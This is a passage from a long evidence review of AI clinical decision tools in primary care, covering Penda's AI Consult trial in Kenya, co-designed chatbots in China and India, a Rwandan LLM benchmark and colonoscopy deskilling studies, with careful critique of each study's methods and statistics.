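| Left in red at the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red after coaching and technical fixes | 20% | 40% |

At first, the rate was about the same in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda then chose a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool and coach others. It also discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care and showed clinicians how their rate compared with their colleagues'. Many were surprised by where they ranked. The rate then fell by about half in the AI group.

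The effect on errors grew over the same period. During the first month, before the coaching began, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could have been due to chance. But Penda also made the tool faster and more reliable during that month, so coaching may not explain all of the growth.

The left-in-red rate is more useful than a count of acknowledged alerts because it depends on whether the notes changed. It also roughly matched the ratings of physicians, who found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis ended in red, 35% where it ended in yellow and 21% where it ended in green. For treatment, they found an error in 34% of visits that ended in green, so an officer who takes the tick as proof that the treatment is right will often be mistaken.

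Another weakness of the measure is that it rewards clinicians for satisfying the AI. An officer can turn an alert green by improving the notes without improving the care, or by following a wrong recommendation. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red, which could mean that they were excellent clinicians or that they had stopped disagreeing with the software.

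#### Two deaths

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including reports of one death in each group. In the group without AI Consult, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died. A silent version of the software, whose alerts the clinician couldn't see, had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died. The software had recommended oxygen, but this was early in the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

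Penda's reviewers judged that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. They found no case in which the AI's advice caused harm, though in three cases the AI failed to warn of a mistake. Reviewers who know that a patient died may overestimate how obvious the right decision was at the time. Still, the infant's case shows why fast responses and reliable pop-ups matter for patient safety.

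### The 2026 randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

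The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided which events counted as treatment failure, without knowing whether the officer had used AI.

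Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%), but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

#### How the adjusted result can reverse the raw one

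The researchers assigned officers to the two groups, and the split of patients between them varied widely from clinic to clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at a clinic like Zimmerman, perhaps because its patients are sicker, the AI group's overall failure rate will look worse even if the tool helps.

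An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

With AI, the failure rate is a quarter lower at each clinic but higher overall, because most of the AI group's patients came from Clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis in effect compares officers at the same clinic and then combines the results. It also allows for differences between individual officers, so one officer with unusually many failures doesn't skew the result.

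Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but this is a likely cause. Their estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation but is weaker support than it sounds, because there were only about 12 failures per clinic and their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, but either number can mislead when quoted alone. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw rates, which slightly favour working without AI, while Michigan Public gives only the 23% reduction. Both correctly report that the difference was not statistically significant.

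#### Why a real benefit could have gone undetected

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Many primary care patients also have illnesses that clear up by themselves, so they recover even after a poor decision.

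The control group may have benefited from AI Consult too. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same chain of clinics, and the researchers assigned officers afresh, so many in the control group had probably just used the tool for weeks. If they had learned from it, as a fall in red alerts on their first drafts suggests, the difference between the groups would shrink.

The outcome measure may also penalise some good decisions. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Patients may have been dissatisfied when they didn't get the medicine they expected. A clinician who follows an alert and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic could therefore see more patients return with a lingering cough, and the panel could count some of those visits as treatment failures.

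The trial also could not rule out rare harms. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

#### Better notes and treatment plans

The panel also rated the quality of the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. For example, if half of treatment plans would have met a given standard without AI, 71% higher odds would raise that share to about 63%.

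This result supports the 2025 study's finding with a different panel and funder. But it also relies on written notes, and the software let officers copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement could be the AI's own text.

The prescribing data show less change. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the control group received antibiotics. Treatment of high blood pressure and malaria did not improve detectably either. These comparisons involved few patients, so they can't rule out moderate improvements. Across all patients, though, officers with AI Consult spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, while running the model cost 4 cents.

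### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the AI's advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, or about 92% together. It rated the advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases and was neutral about the other 40.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel also judged whether each decision was clinically justified. The counts below come from Agweyu and colleagues' published flow diagram.

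| What the clinician did | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

The panel judged 71.6% of the decisions unjustified. In about two-thirds of those, the clinician had followed part of the advice rather than dismissing the alert. For example, an alert might recommend stopping an antibiotic, checking a child's oxygen level and explaining when to return, and the clinician might only stop the antibiotic.

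When clinicians rejected the AI's advice completely, the panel agreed with them in only 18 of 232 cases. If the panel was right, a safety check that depends on clinicians overruling the AI at the right moments would work badly.

The panel worked from records, so it may have missed things the officer knew, such as that the patient couldn't afford a test or had refused an injection. Officers who see five or six patients an hour probably don't write all of that down. The panel also saw the AI's advice before judging the officer's response, so automation bias may have affected its verdicts too.

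Still, missing information or bias is unlikely to explain most of the 716 decisions. The main problem in this trial was that clinicians relied too little on the AI.

### Why clinicians ignored good advice

In laboratory studies, clinicians often follow AI too readily, as the radiologists did when they saw wrong ratings for mammograms. The contrast with Nairobi does not mean that clinical officers there are simply more sceptical.

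Part of the contrast comes from how often the AI was wrong. Researchers who plant errors give clinicians many chances to follow bad advice. Among the 1,000 red alerts, clinicians had about 22 chances to ignore sound advice for each chance to follow unsafe advice. The same clinician can make both mistakes, and the audit of the first version suggests that many did, since clinicians ignored most of the good advice and kept more than half of the harmful advice.

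The timing of the alert probably matters too, because the officer has already chosen a treatment when it appears, and accepting it means admitting a mistake. In the German screening study, where alerts also appeared after radiologists had decided, the radiologists rejected about half of them. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the pathologists in the lung study saw the model's answer on screen and still often gave a wrong diagnosis when the model was right.

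Changing a decision is harder in a clinic than in an experiment with written cases. An officer can ignore an alert with one click, but acting on it may mean calling a patient back from the pharmacy or ordering a test that the patient must pay for. Patients paid cash for more than four in ten visits in the 2025 study. Clinicians with AI Consult also spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit in that study, compared with 13.0 minutes without it, and most of the extra time went into visits with many checks. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so officers may have spent less effort on the alerts once the study and its coaching had ended.

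Poor advice is a weaker explanation for the red alerts, given that the panel approved of 92% of them. But Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, although they are seldom wrong. Another clinician complained in the 2025 survey that the tool flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. After a few alerts like that, an officer could stop reading them closely.

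A lack of encouragement is the best-supported explanation for the fall in adherence. Clinicians began fixing many more of the flagged problems in 2025 after Penda coached them and showed them their rankings. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. The two studies measured responses to alerts differently, so their figures can't show how much adherence fell. A trial that gave every officer AI Consult but coached only half of them would test this explanation directly.

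If the officers had followed all 1,000 red alerts, they would have acted on 918 sound recommendations and 42 unsafe or inappropriate ones. That would probably help patients overall, unless the bad advice was far more dangerous than the good advice was useful. But coaching officers to accept alerts also makes them less likely to stop a bad one, so Penda would need someone else to check the alerts regularly, especially after a change of model.

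## Whether designing a tool with its users makes it more reliable

Co-design means developing a tool with the people who will use it or be treated with it, and giving them a say in what it does. Penda changed AI Consult repeatedly after watching clinicians use it, but nobody tested whether any single change helped. Much of the case for co-design has the same weakness.

Designing a tool with its users might improve it in three ways. The output might become more accurate, for example because a nurse explains a local abbreviation to the engineers. The tool might fit the working day better, because the engineers learn that the clinic's internet is slow. And people might be readier to act on the output, because it recommends only drugs they can get. One of these improvements doesn't always bring the others. A chatbot that asks fewer questions suits a busy clinic but may miss a symptom, and a tool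 that people trust more does more damage when it is wrong.

### PreA, before and after training on local conversations

The most direct comparison comes from China, where many patients go to a hospital specialist without a referral. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PreA, a chatbot that interviews these patients on a phone before the appointment. It then writes the specialist a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. PreA runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

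The team developed PreA in two rounds. In the first, 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 physicians from 11 provinces tried to provoke harmful, biased or unhelpful answers, and the engineers revised the chatbot's instructions in response. In the second, the team used an LLM to write profiles of 600 simulated patients based on real cases, and five clinicians checked the profiles. PreA interviewed 300 of these patients, which were programmed to cause the difficulties that community members had described. Experts scored the conversations and reports out of 5, and any score below 3 led to another revision.

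The participants pointed out that ordinary records often leave out a patient's other illnesses, so PreA's report includes them. They also wanted an interview of eight to ten exchanges. Primary care doctors suggested which questions yield the most information, and their suggestions roughly halved the length of interviews in pilot tests, to under four minutes.

The team had also recorded 515 consultations at rural clinics and urban health centres in the same 11 provinces. It fine-tuned a second version of PreA on the transcripts, training the model further to imitate them. Both versions then interviewed the 300 software patients not previously used with PreA, and experts scored the reports without knowing which version had written them.

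| Average score out of 5 | Co-designed PreA | PreA after fine-tuning on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The fine-tuned version gave no diagnosis for 90 of the 300 patients (30.0%) and failed to suggest needed tests for 118 (39.3%). It sometimes left out the patient's age and sex, and it copied the brusque tone of overworked doctors. A community health worker had warned that training on old conversations would "just teach it our old problems", according to the team's own account, *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset*.

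#### Participation or better instructions?

Both versions of the chatbot were co-designed, although that account contrasts a co-designed model with one trained on data. The second version added fine-tuning, which Tao and colleagues note overrode the co-designed instructions wherever the two conflicted. The experiment therefore shows that training on ordinary recordings spoiled a good chatbot. It can't show that co-design had made the chatbot good, because the team didn't test a version without co-design.

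Two experienced doctors given a week to write instructions for the same model would probably have told it to record age and sex, take a full history, always offer possible diagnoses, and follow guidelines when suggesting tests. Those instructions address nearly every fault of the fine-tuned version, and writing them doesn't require patients to attend a workshop. Participation would have added nothing to diagnostic accuracy on this test if the doctors' chatbot also scored about 4.7, but a full point if it scored 3.7.

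Better instructions can help, whoever writes them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google chatbots built on the same LLM. One followed a structured workflow to prepare patients for an appointment, and the other had only minimal instructions. In 866 conversations with 802 American adults, the structured chatbot's answers fitted the patient's health context 98.9% of the time, a rate 8.5% higher than the other chatbot's. The experiment tested the workflow, not how Google developed it, so it doesn't show whether patients would have produced a better one.

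The scoring also favoured PreA. The test patients came from the same batch of 600 as the ones used to develop it. The judges came from the panel that had guided its development, and they used a scale produced by the co-design process. Even without labels, the judges may have recognised the fine-tuned version by its curt style. In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the study, Basu (2026) calls the simulation the least rigorous part of the paper and treats its result as a hypothesis for later trials. Basu adds that the result is evidence against using raw local recordings, and that carefully selected dialogues might do better.

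#### The hospital trial

Tao and colleagues then tested the co-designed version with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone (691), use it with staff help (689), or see the specialist without it (689). The trial mainly measured how well PreA fitted into the hospitals' work.

Consultations averaged 4.41 minutes without PreA and 3.14 minutes after patients had used it alone, a reduction of 28.7% (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading PreA's report and 4 seconds reading the control group's, so the net saving was about 65 seconds per patient, or 24%. Patients spent more time overall because the interview with PreA added three and a half minutes. Basu therefore describes the gain as partly a shift of effort from doctors to patients.

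Staff help made no detectable difference. In a separate, non-randomised comparison, doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, while similar doctors outside it saw 24.8.

On a five-point scale, doctors rated the report's value for coordinating care at 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without it. The control report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have scored higher. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without it, but they knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their answers.

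It is less clear whether doctors acted on the reports. Tao and colleagues trained software to distinguish the clinical notes of patients who used PreA from those of patients who didn't, and it did little better than guessing. They take this as a sign that doctors weren't copying the chatbot. It could equally mean that the reports rarely changed doctors' decisions, although 72 of the 111 specialists called PreA useful for their decisions. PreA's diagnosis matched the doctor's note in 66.7% of the cases that experts compared. Outright disagreement was rare, but many notes had no diagnosis to compare. The trial did not check diagnoses against a reference standard or count patients harmed by wrong diagnoses.

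The trial also did not test co-design, because patients in the control group had no chatbot. A chatbot with instructions from two doctors alone might have saved just as much time.

#### A related trial of a different chatbot

A second trial, published the same day by an overlapping team, is easy to confuse with the first. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested P&P Care, which gives health advice to people at home and in their communities. In co-design role-plays, engineers acted as patients who struggled to describe their symptoms, while patients and health workers acted as designers and criticised the prototypes.

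The trial randomly assigned 2,113 people in 11 provinces to use P&P Care with or without short preparatory lessons. Those who had the lessons showed a better grasp of their health needs in their conversations, scoring 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.34. Both groups used the same co-designed chatbot, so the trial measures the effect of the lessons. The lessons did come out of the workshops, where older people said they didn't know how to start a conversation with a chatbot.

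Li and colleagues also collected 110 recordings of ordinary primary care, which may help explain why fine-tuning harmed PreA. In 39% of them, the clinician examined the patient, for instance by listening to the chest or measuring blood pressure. A transcript of such a visit may go straight from a complaint to a prescription because the doctor never said the findings aloud. A chatbot that imitates these transcripts would also learn to leave out the evidence.

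The best support for co-design in this project comes from a problem found in field testing. The first workshops took place in Beijing. When the team tried the chatbot with 50 patients in the other ten provinces, only 4 of 10 in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing could finish a consultation, because the connection kept failing. The engineers added offline functions and reduced the amount of data the chatbot needed. In the later trial, only 31 of 2,202 people dropped out because of network trouble. The mountain test had only ten patients, and the later trial also ran outside the mountains, but a drop from six failures in ten to about one in seventy is hard to attribute to chance.

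### What Google learned in Thai clinics

Google ran into similar problems later in development, after it had an accurate model. In Thailand, nurses photograph the eyes of people with diabetes and send the images to specialists, who look for retinal damage that can cause blindness. The results could take up to ten weeks, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Google's system could read an image in about ten minutes, with around 90% accuracy in the laboratory.

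For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images, and for safety it rejected images below a set standard. The nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

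Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong with the photograph. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing images. The software also had to upload each image to a remote server, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to 10 patients in its first two hours.

The laboratory figure left out patients whose images the system rejected, but this evidence doesn't show that the system misread the images it accepted. Visiting a clinic with a camera and a stopwatch would have revealed the lighting problems and slow internet before anyone finished the model. This supports studying the workplace early, which a company can do without giving nurses any say in the design.

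The fieldwork ran alongside a larger accuracy study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which analysed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. It found 91.4% of those cases, while the specialists found 84.8%. A comment on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, accepted that the system was robust but said important questions remained unanswered, including some about its supposed practical advantages, such as making patients more likely to attend a referral.

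### Chatbots that local experts correct

Developers can't foresee every problem, so some let local experts keep correcting a tool after launch. Microsoft Research and its Indian partners have built two such chatbots on the same software, with very different results.

#### CataractBot

CataractBot answers questions from patients awaiting or recovering from cataract surgery at an eye hospital in Bangalore. Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (*CataractBot*, 2024) began by interviewing four eye doctors and two coordinators, who handle scheduling and other practical matters. The doctors might see 50 patients and perform ten operations in a day, so the team let them approve an answer with one click and write corrections in shorthand.

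The chatbot replies at once from a collection of information that hospital staff have approved, and labels the reply as unverified. The operating doctor then receives the question and answer, and marks whether the answer is accurate and complete. If it isn't, the doctor writes a correction, which the chatbot merges into a new reply. If the doctor hasn't responded within three hours, a second doctor gets the question. A senior surgeon decides which corrections to add to the collection for future replies.

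In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) followed 318 patients and relatives for 24 weeks. Five doctors and two coordinators had 1,797 answers to check, or about 11 a day between them. They approved 1,347, rejected 319 and never responded to 131. In 45% of the rejected cases, the chatbot had only replied that it didn't know. The reviewers judged the other rejected answers, about a tenth of the total, to be wrong or incomplete. The researchers found invented content in five replies.

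Reviewers approved 65.6% of answers in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. This is the best evidence from either chatbot that corrections improve later answers, though the approval rate would also have risen if doctors had become busier or more trusting. A hospital could check whether the answers improved by asking outside experts to grade early and late ones in random order.

Some corrections reflected a doctor's preference. The chatbot told one patient to wait 10 days after surgery before washing their hair, and a doctor approved the answer. Another doctor changed it to two weeks, and the surgeon added that to the collection as well. The chatbot then gave different patients different answers, and each doctor kept correcting it. Having several experts correct a tool can therefore make it less consistent unless someone settles their disagreements.

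A check took 160 minutes on average. That is quick for a surgeon, but a patient who asks on the morning of an operation whether they can drink coffee may do so before the doctor answers.

#### ASHABot

In Rajasthan, village health workers called ASHAs visit pregnant women and newborns after only three or four weeks of initial training. They report to nurse-midwives, who have 18 months of training and look after several villages. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) gave 20 ASHAs a chatbot that answers health questions in Hindi, by text or voice, from government handbooks and other approved documents.

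Field staff from Khushi Baby, a local charity, helped to prepare the chatbot. They collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask, and the chatbot couldn't answer 76 of them until the team added more documents. The staff also found that its Hindi was too formal and that a translation fault turned "ASHA" into "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi.

ASHABot sends the nurse-midwives only the questions it can't answer, to limit their workload. Once at least three have given a relevant reply, the software combines the replies, taking the majority view if they conflict, and sends the result to the ASHA. Doctors on the research team approve anything that goes into the permanent collection.

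The procedure rarely produced an answer. Over 107 days, ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions and the chatbot couldn't answer 264. It sent 6,915 prompts to 15 nurse-midwives, about four a day each, and they agreed to answer only 22% of them. Only 19 questions got a combined answer, after 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHA had usually found the answer elsewhere.

The nurse-midwives explained why in interviews. Nobody paid them for the extra work, and some feared that colleagues would judge them for not knowing an answer. Many questions lacked essential facts, such as whether a dose was for the mother or the baby, and the chatbot gave them no way to ask. The chatbot thanked them for every answer but never told them whether they were right.

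The doctors in Bangalore ignored only about 1% of medical questions. They were answering their own patients, and a good correction saved them work later. Reviewers there left 25% of logistical questions unchecked. Correcting an answer about one patient's appointment, for example, would save no work later. A correction system seems to depend heavily on whether the experts benefit from making corrections.

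Nurse-midwives also can't catch errors in the answers ASHABot gives with confidence, however diligent they are, because they never see those answers. In a pilot, testers marked 9 of its 299 substantive answers (3%) as inaccurate. Three of those errors came from contradictions in government documents. Two doctors who graded other samples gave average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%. At the pilot's 3% error rate, about 40 of the 1,348 answers in the field would have been wrong. Yet the 18 ASHAs interviewed after two months of use recalled only two answers that conflicted with what they knew, and the chatbot was right both times.

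The ASHAs acted on the chatbot's answers. One showed two women its explanation that a contraceptive injection doesn't cause infertility, and both came for the injection the next morning. Several said they would believe the chatbot over their nurse-midwife, partly because its welcome message mentioned the state health ministry. Such trust increases both the benefit of correct answers and the danger of wrong ones. Researchers and charity staff monitored the conversations during the study, but that would be hard to keep up for India's nearly one million ASHAs.

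### Letting health workers write the test

Users can also help test a model they had no part in building. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions from their daily work in Kinyarwanda. The workers sent in 7,143 questions, and local nurses kept 5,609. Rwandan doctors and nurses then answered them, as did five LLMs.

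Experts scored the answers to 506 of the questions on 11 measures, which local advisers had helped to adapt. These included understanding of the Rwandan context and possible bias against particular groups. All five models outscored local general practitioners. The English answers from Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 out of 5, about 0.83 points above the practitioners' average. Testing in Kinyarwanda revealed problems that an English test would have missed. Four of the models scored about 0.15 points lower than in English, and the fifth, a specialised medical model called Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable.

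Nobody in Rwanda had helped to design these models, so a tool can evidently give good answers to local questions without co-design. The size of the models' lead over clinicians is less certain, because the experts seemed to prefer long, structured answers and the doctors wrote short ones. The doctors fell furthest behind because they left out important information, which may matter less to a health worker who can call back and ask another question.

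The test questions were also clearer than those in real work, because the researchers had trained the workers to describe each case fully, nurses threw out 21% of the questions as unclear or incomplete, and linguists corrected the transcripts. This screening would have removed most vague questions of the kind that ASHABot's nurse-midwives could not answer. Every exchange was a single question and answer, and no patient received the advice. The protocol *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* describes a follow-up study of LLM help for Rwandan health workers.

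Researchers can reuse a set of local questions whenever a new model appears, which is a big advantage over a workshop. Similar work is under way elsewhere. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs, including one from the Rwandan study, on 507 Kenyan cases. *Using human-centered design to shape locally relevant AI in health care* (Wanjiru and Newton, 2025) reports that primary care nurses in three counties helped to write such cases, and that nearly all were encountering AI for the first time.

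Scoring the answers costs far more than generating them. Rutunda and colleagues paid $9.17 for each expert assessment, while an LLM's answer costs less than half a cent. Even at a tenth of the expert price, checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* later used the Rwandan material to compare human evaluators with an AI judge, but an AI judge may have the same weaknesses as the model it is grading.

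### Objections to co-design

Co-design is slow enough that a tool's model may be outdated by the time its trial is published. Li and colleagues held their first workshops in September 2024 and published their trial in January 2026, when much stronger models than GPT-4o mini were available. Basu warns that PreA's results apply only to the version in the trial, because the same design on a newer model could do better or worse. This matters most for workshops that refine a chatbot's wording. But an offline mode for mountain villages, or a report that includes a patient's other illnesses, should remain useful after the hospital replaces the model.

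The people who help design a tool may not represent the people who will use it. Beijing residents could not have discovered the connection failures in Sichuan. In Bangalore, the team's opening interviews included no patients, and one doctor said patients ask hardly 10% of the questions and relatives ask the rest. But in the 24-week study, patients sent 53% of the messages. The team had also expected less educated users to prefer voice messages, but voice was the least popular way to ask. An earlier study of CataractBot with 55 participants had not corrected either expectation, so even a test with real users can mislead if it is small.

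Users may also ask for things that make a tool less accurate. PreA's short interview reflects what patients and doctors wanted, but a limit of about ten exchanges could cut off a patient who mentions chest pain last. Tao and colleagues did not compare it with a longer interview. The Thai nurses would probably have welcomed a system that accepted darker photographs, but if it had missed disease in some of those photographs, patients would have gone home falsely reassured instead of making an annoying trip. Designers should give users much of the say over the length of a form or the language of a reply, but they need to test any change to a safety threshold on cases with known answers before adopting it, even if users want it.

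The lack of a proper comparison is the most serious problem. The table shows what each study measured and what it compared.

| Study | What it measured | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| PreA with software patients | Accuracy | The co-designed chatbot before and after fine-tuning |
| PreA in hospitals | Fit with the work, and traces of influence on doctors' notes | PreA and no chatbot |
| P&P Care | Users' grasp of their health needs | The same chatbot with and without lessons |
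| Google's system in Thai clinics | Fit with the work | Nothing; observation and interviews |
| CataractBot | Accuracy, as judged by its own reviewers, and their workload | Early and late weeks |
| ASHABot | Accuracy in a pilot, then use, trust and workload | Nothing in the field |
| Rwandan questions | Accuracy | LLMs and local clinicians |

None of these studies compares a tool designed with its users to an equally careful one designed without them. A hospital group could run that comparison fairly cheaply. One team would write a chatbot's instructions from guidelines and a few days of observing clinics. Another would use the same model, budget and deadline but share the decisions with patients and staff. The researchers would then randomly assign each clinic one version. Experts who had worked with neither team would score the answers. The researchers would also plant errors to see whether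 staff who had helped design their version were better at catching its mistakes, or more inclined to forgive them.

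## Whether working with AI builds or erodes skill

A clinic might accept that its nurse misses more of the AI's errors than a distant specialist would, as long as working with the AI makes the nurse a better clinician. To find out whether it does, the clinic has to test the nurse without the AI. Suppose the nurse reads 85% of chest X-rays correctly with the AI and 70% without it. Only the 70% measures the nurse's own skill, since the 85% also depends on the AI. To tell whether the AI has improved or damaged that skill, the clinic also needs to know how well the nurse read X-rays before the AI arrived.

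Working with AI can harm clinicians' unaided performance in several ways, and each needs its own comparison. Deskilled clinicians do worse without the tool than they did before they started using it. Trainees who have always worked with AI may never acquire the skill. They have no earlier scores for comparison, so researchers need to compare them with trainees who learned without AI. Clinicians can also pick up bad habits, such as searching only the parts of an image that the software has marked.

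### The Polish colonoscopy study

Some of the best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so many hospitals already track this rate. The AI analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth.

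At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using this software on some days and not on others, as part of a trial. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. It left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the launch, while doctors were getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

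Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

On the days when the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was about three points lower than their rate before the software arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. A hospital that compared only its AI days with its other days since then would conclude that the software had raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may exaggerate its benefit in the same way, because the doctors in those trials often work both with and without it.

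#### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. This freed appointments for patients on the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors searched as carefully as before.

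A change in patients could explain both later figures. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software raised the detection rate by about 20% in relative terms. If the doctors' skill was unchanged and they could find adenomas in 22.4% of the new patients unaided, the software should have raised the rate to about 27%. The actual rate of 25.3% is within the margin of error of that estimate.

The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, is weak evidence the other way. Healthier patients should have had fewer of these too, but the doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. That fits better with doctors overlooking small growths. But they found only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, so a real change in patients could have gone unnoticed.

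Chance may also have made the starting rate unusually high. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as often happens when an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one. Much of the drop came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. If those five had kept their original rate, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26.4%. The other 14 doctors' combined rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance.

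#### Lost ability or a new habit

Even if the decline is real, three months is a short time for doctors averaging nearly 28 years' experience to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when the AI was off. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the doctors used AI.

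The study provoked several letters. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, and that this isn't necessarily harmful. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it can't test that idea. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry instead that doctors learn to look for the software's markings and stop looking for growths. A doctor who kept this habit when working without AI would miss adenomas despite still being able to recognise them. Patients would be no better off than if the doctor had lost that ability, but a habit should be easier to correct.

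In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as generating a hypothesis, and ask for trials to test it.

### Studies that found no decline

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, and then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more, rather than counting adenomas.

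| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
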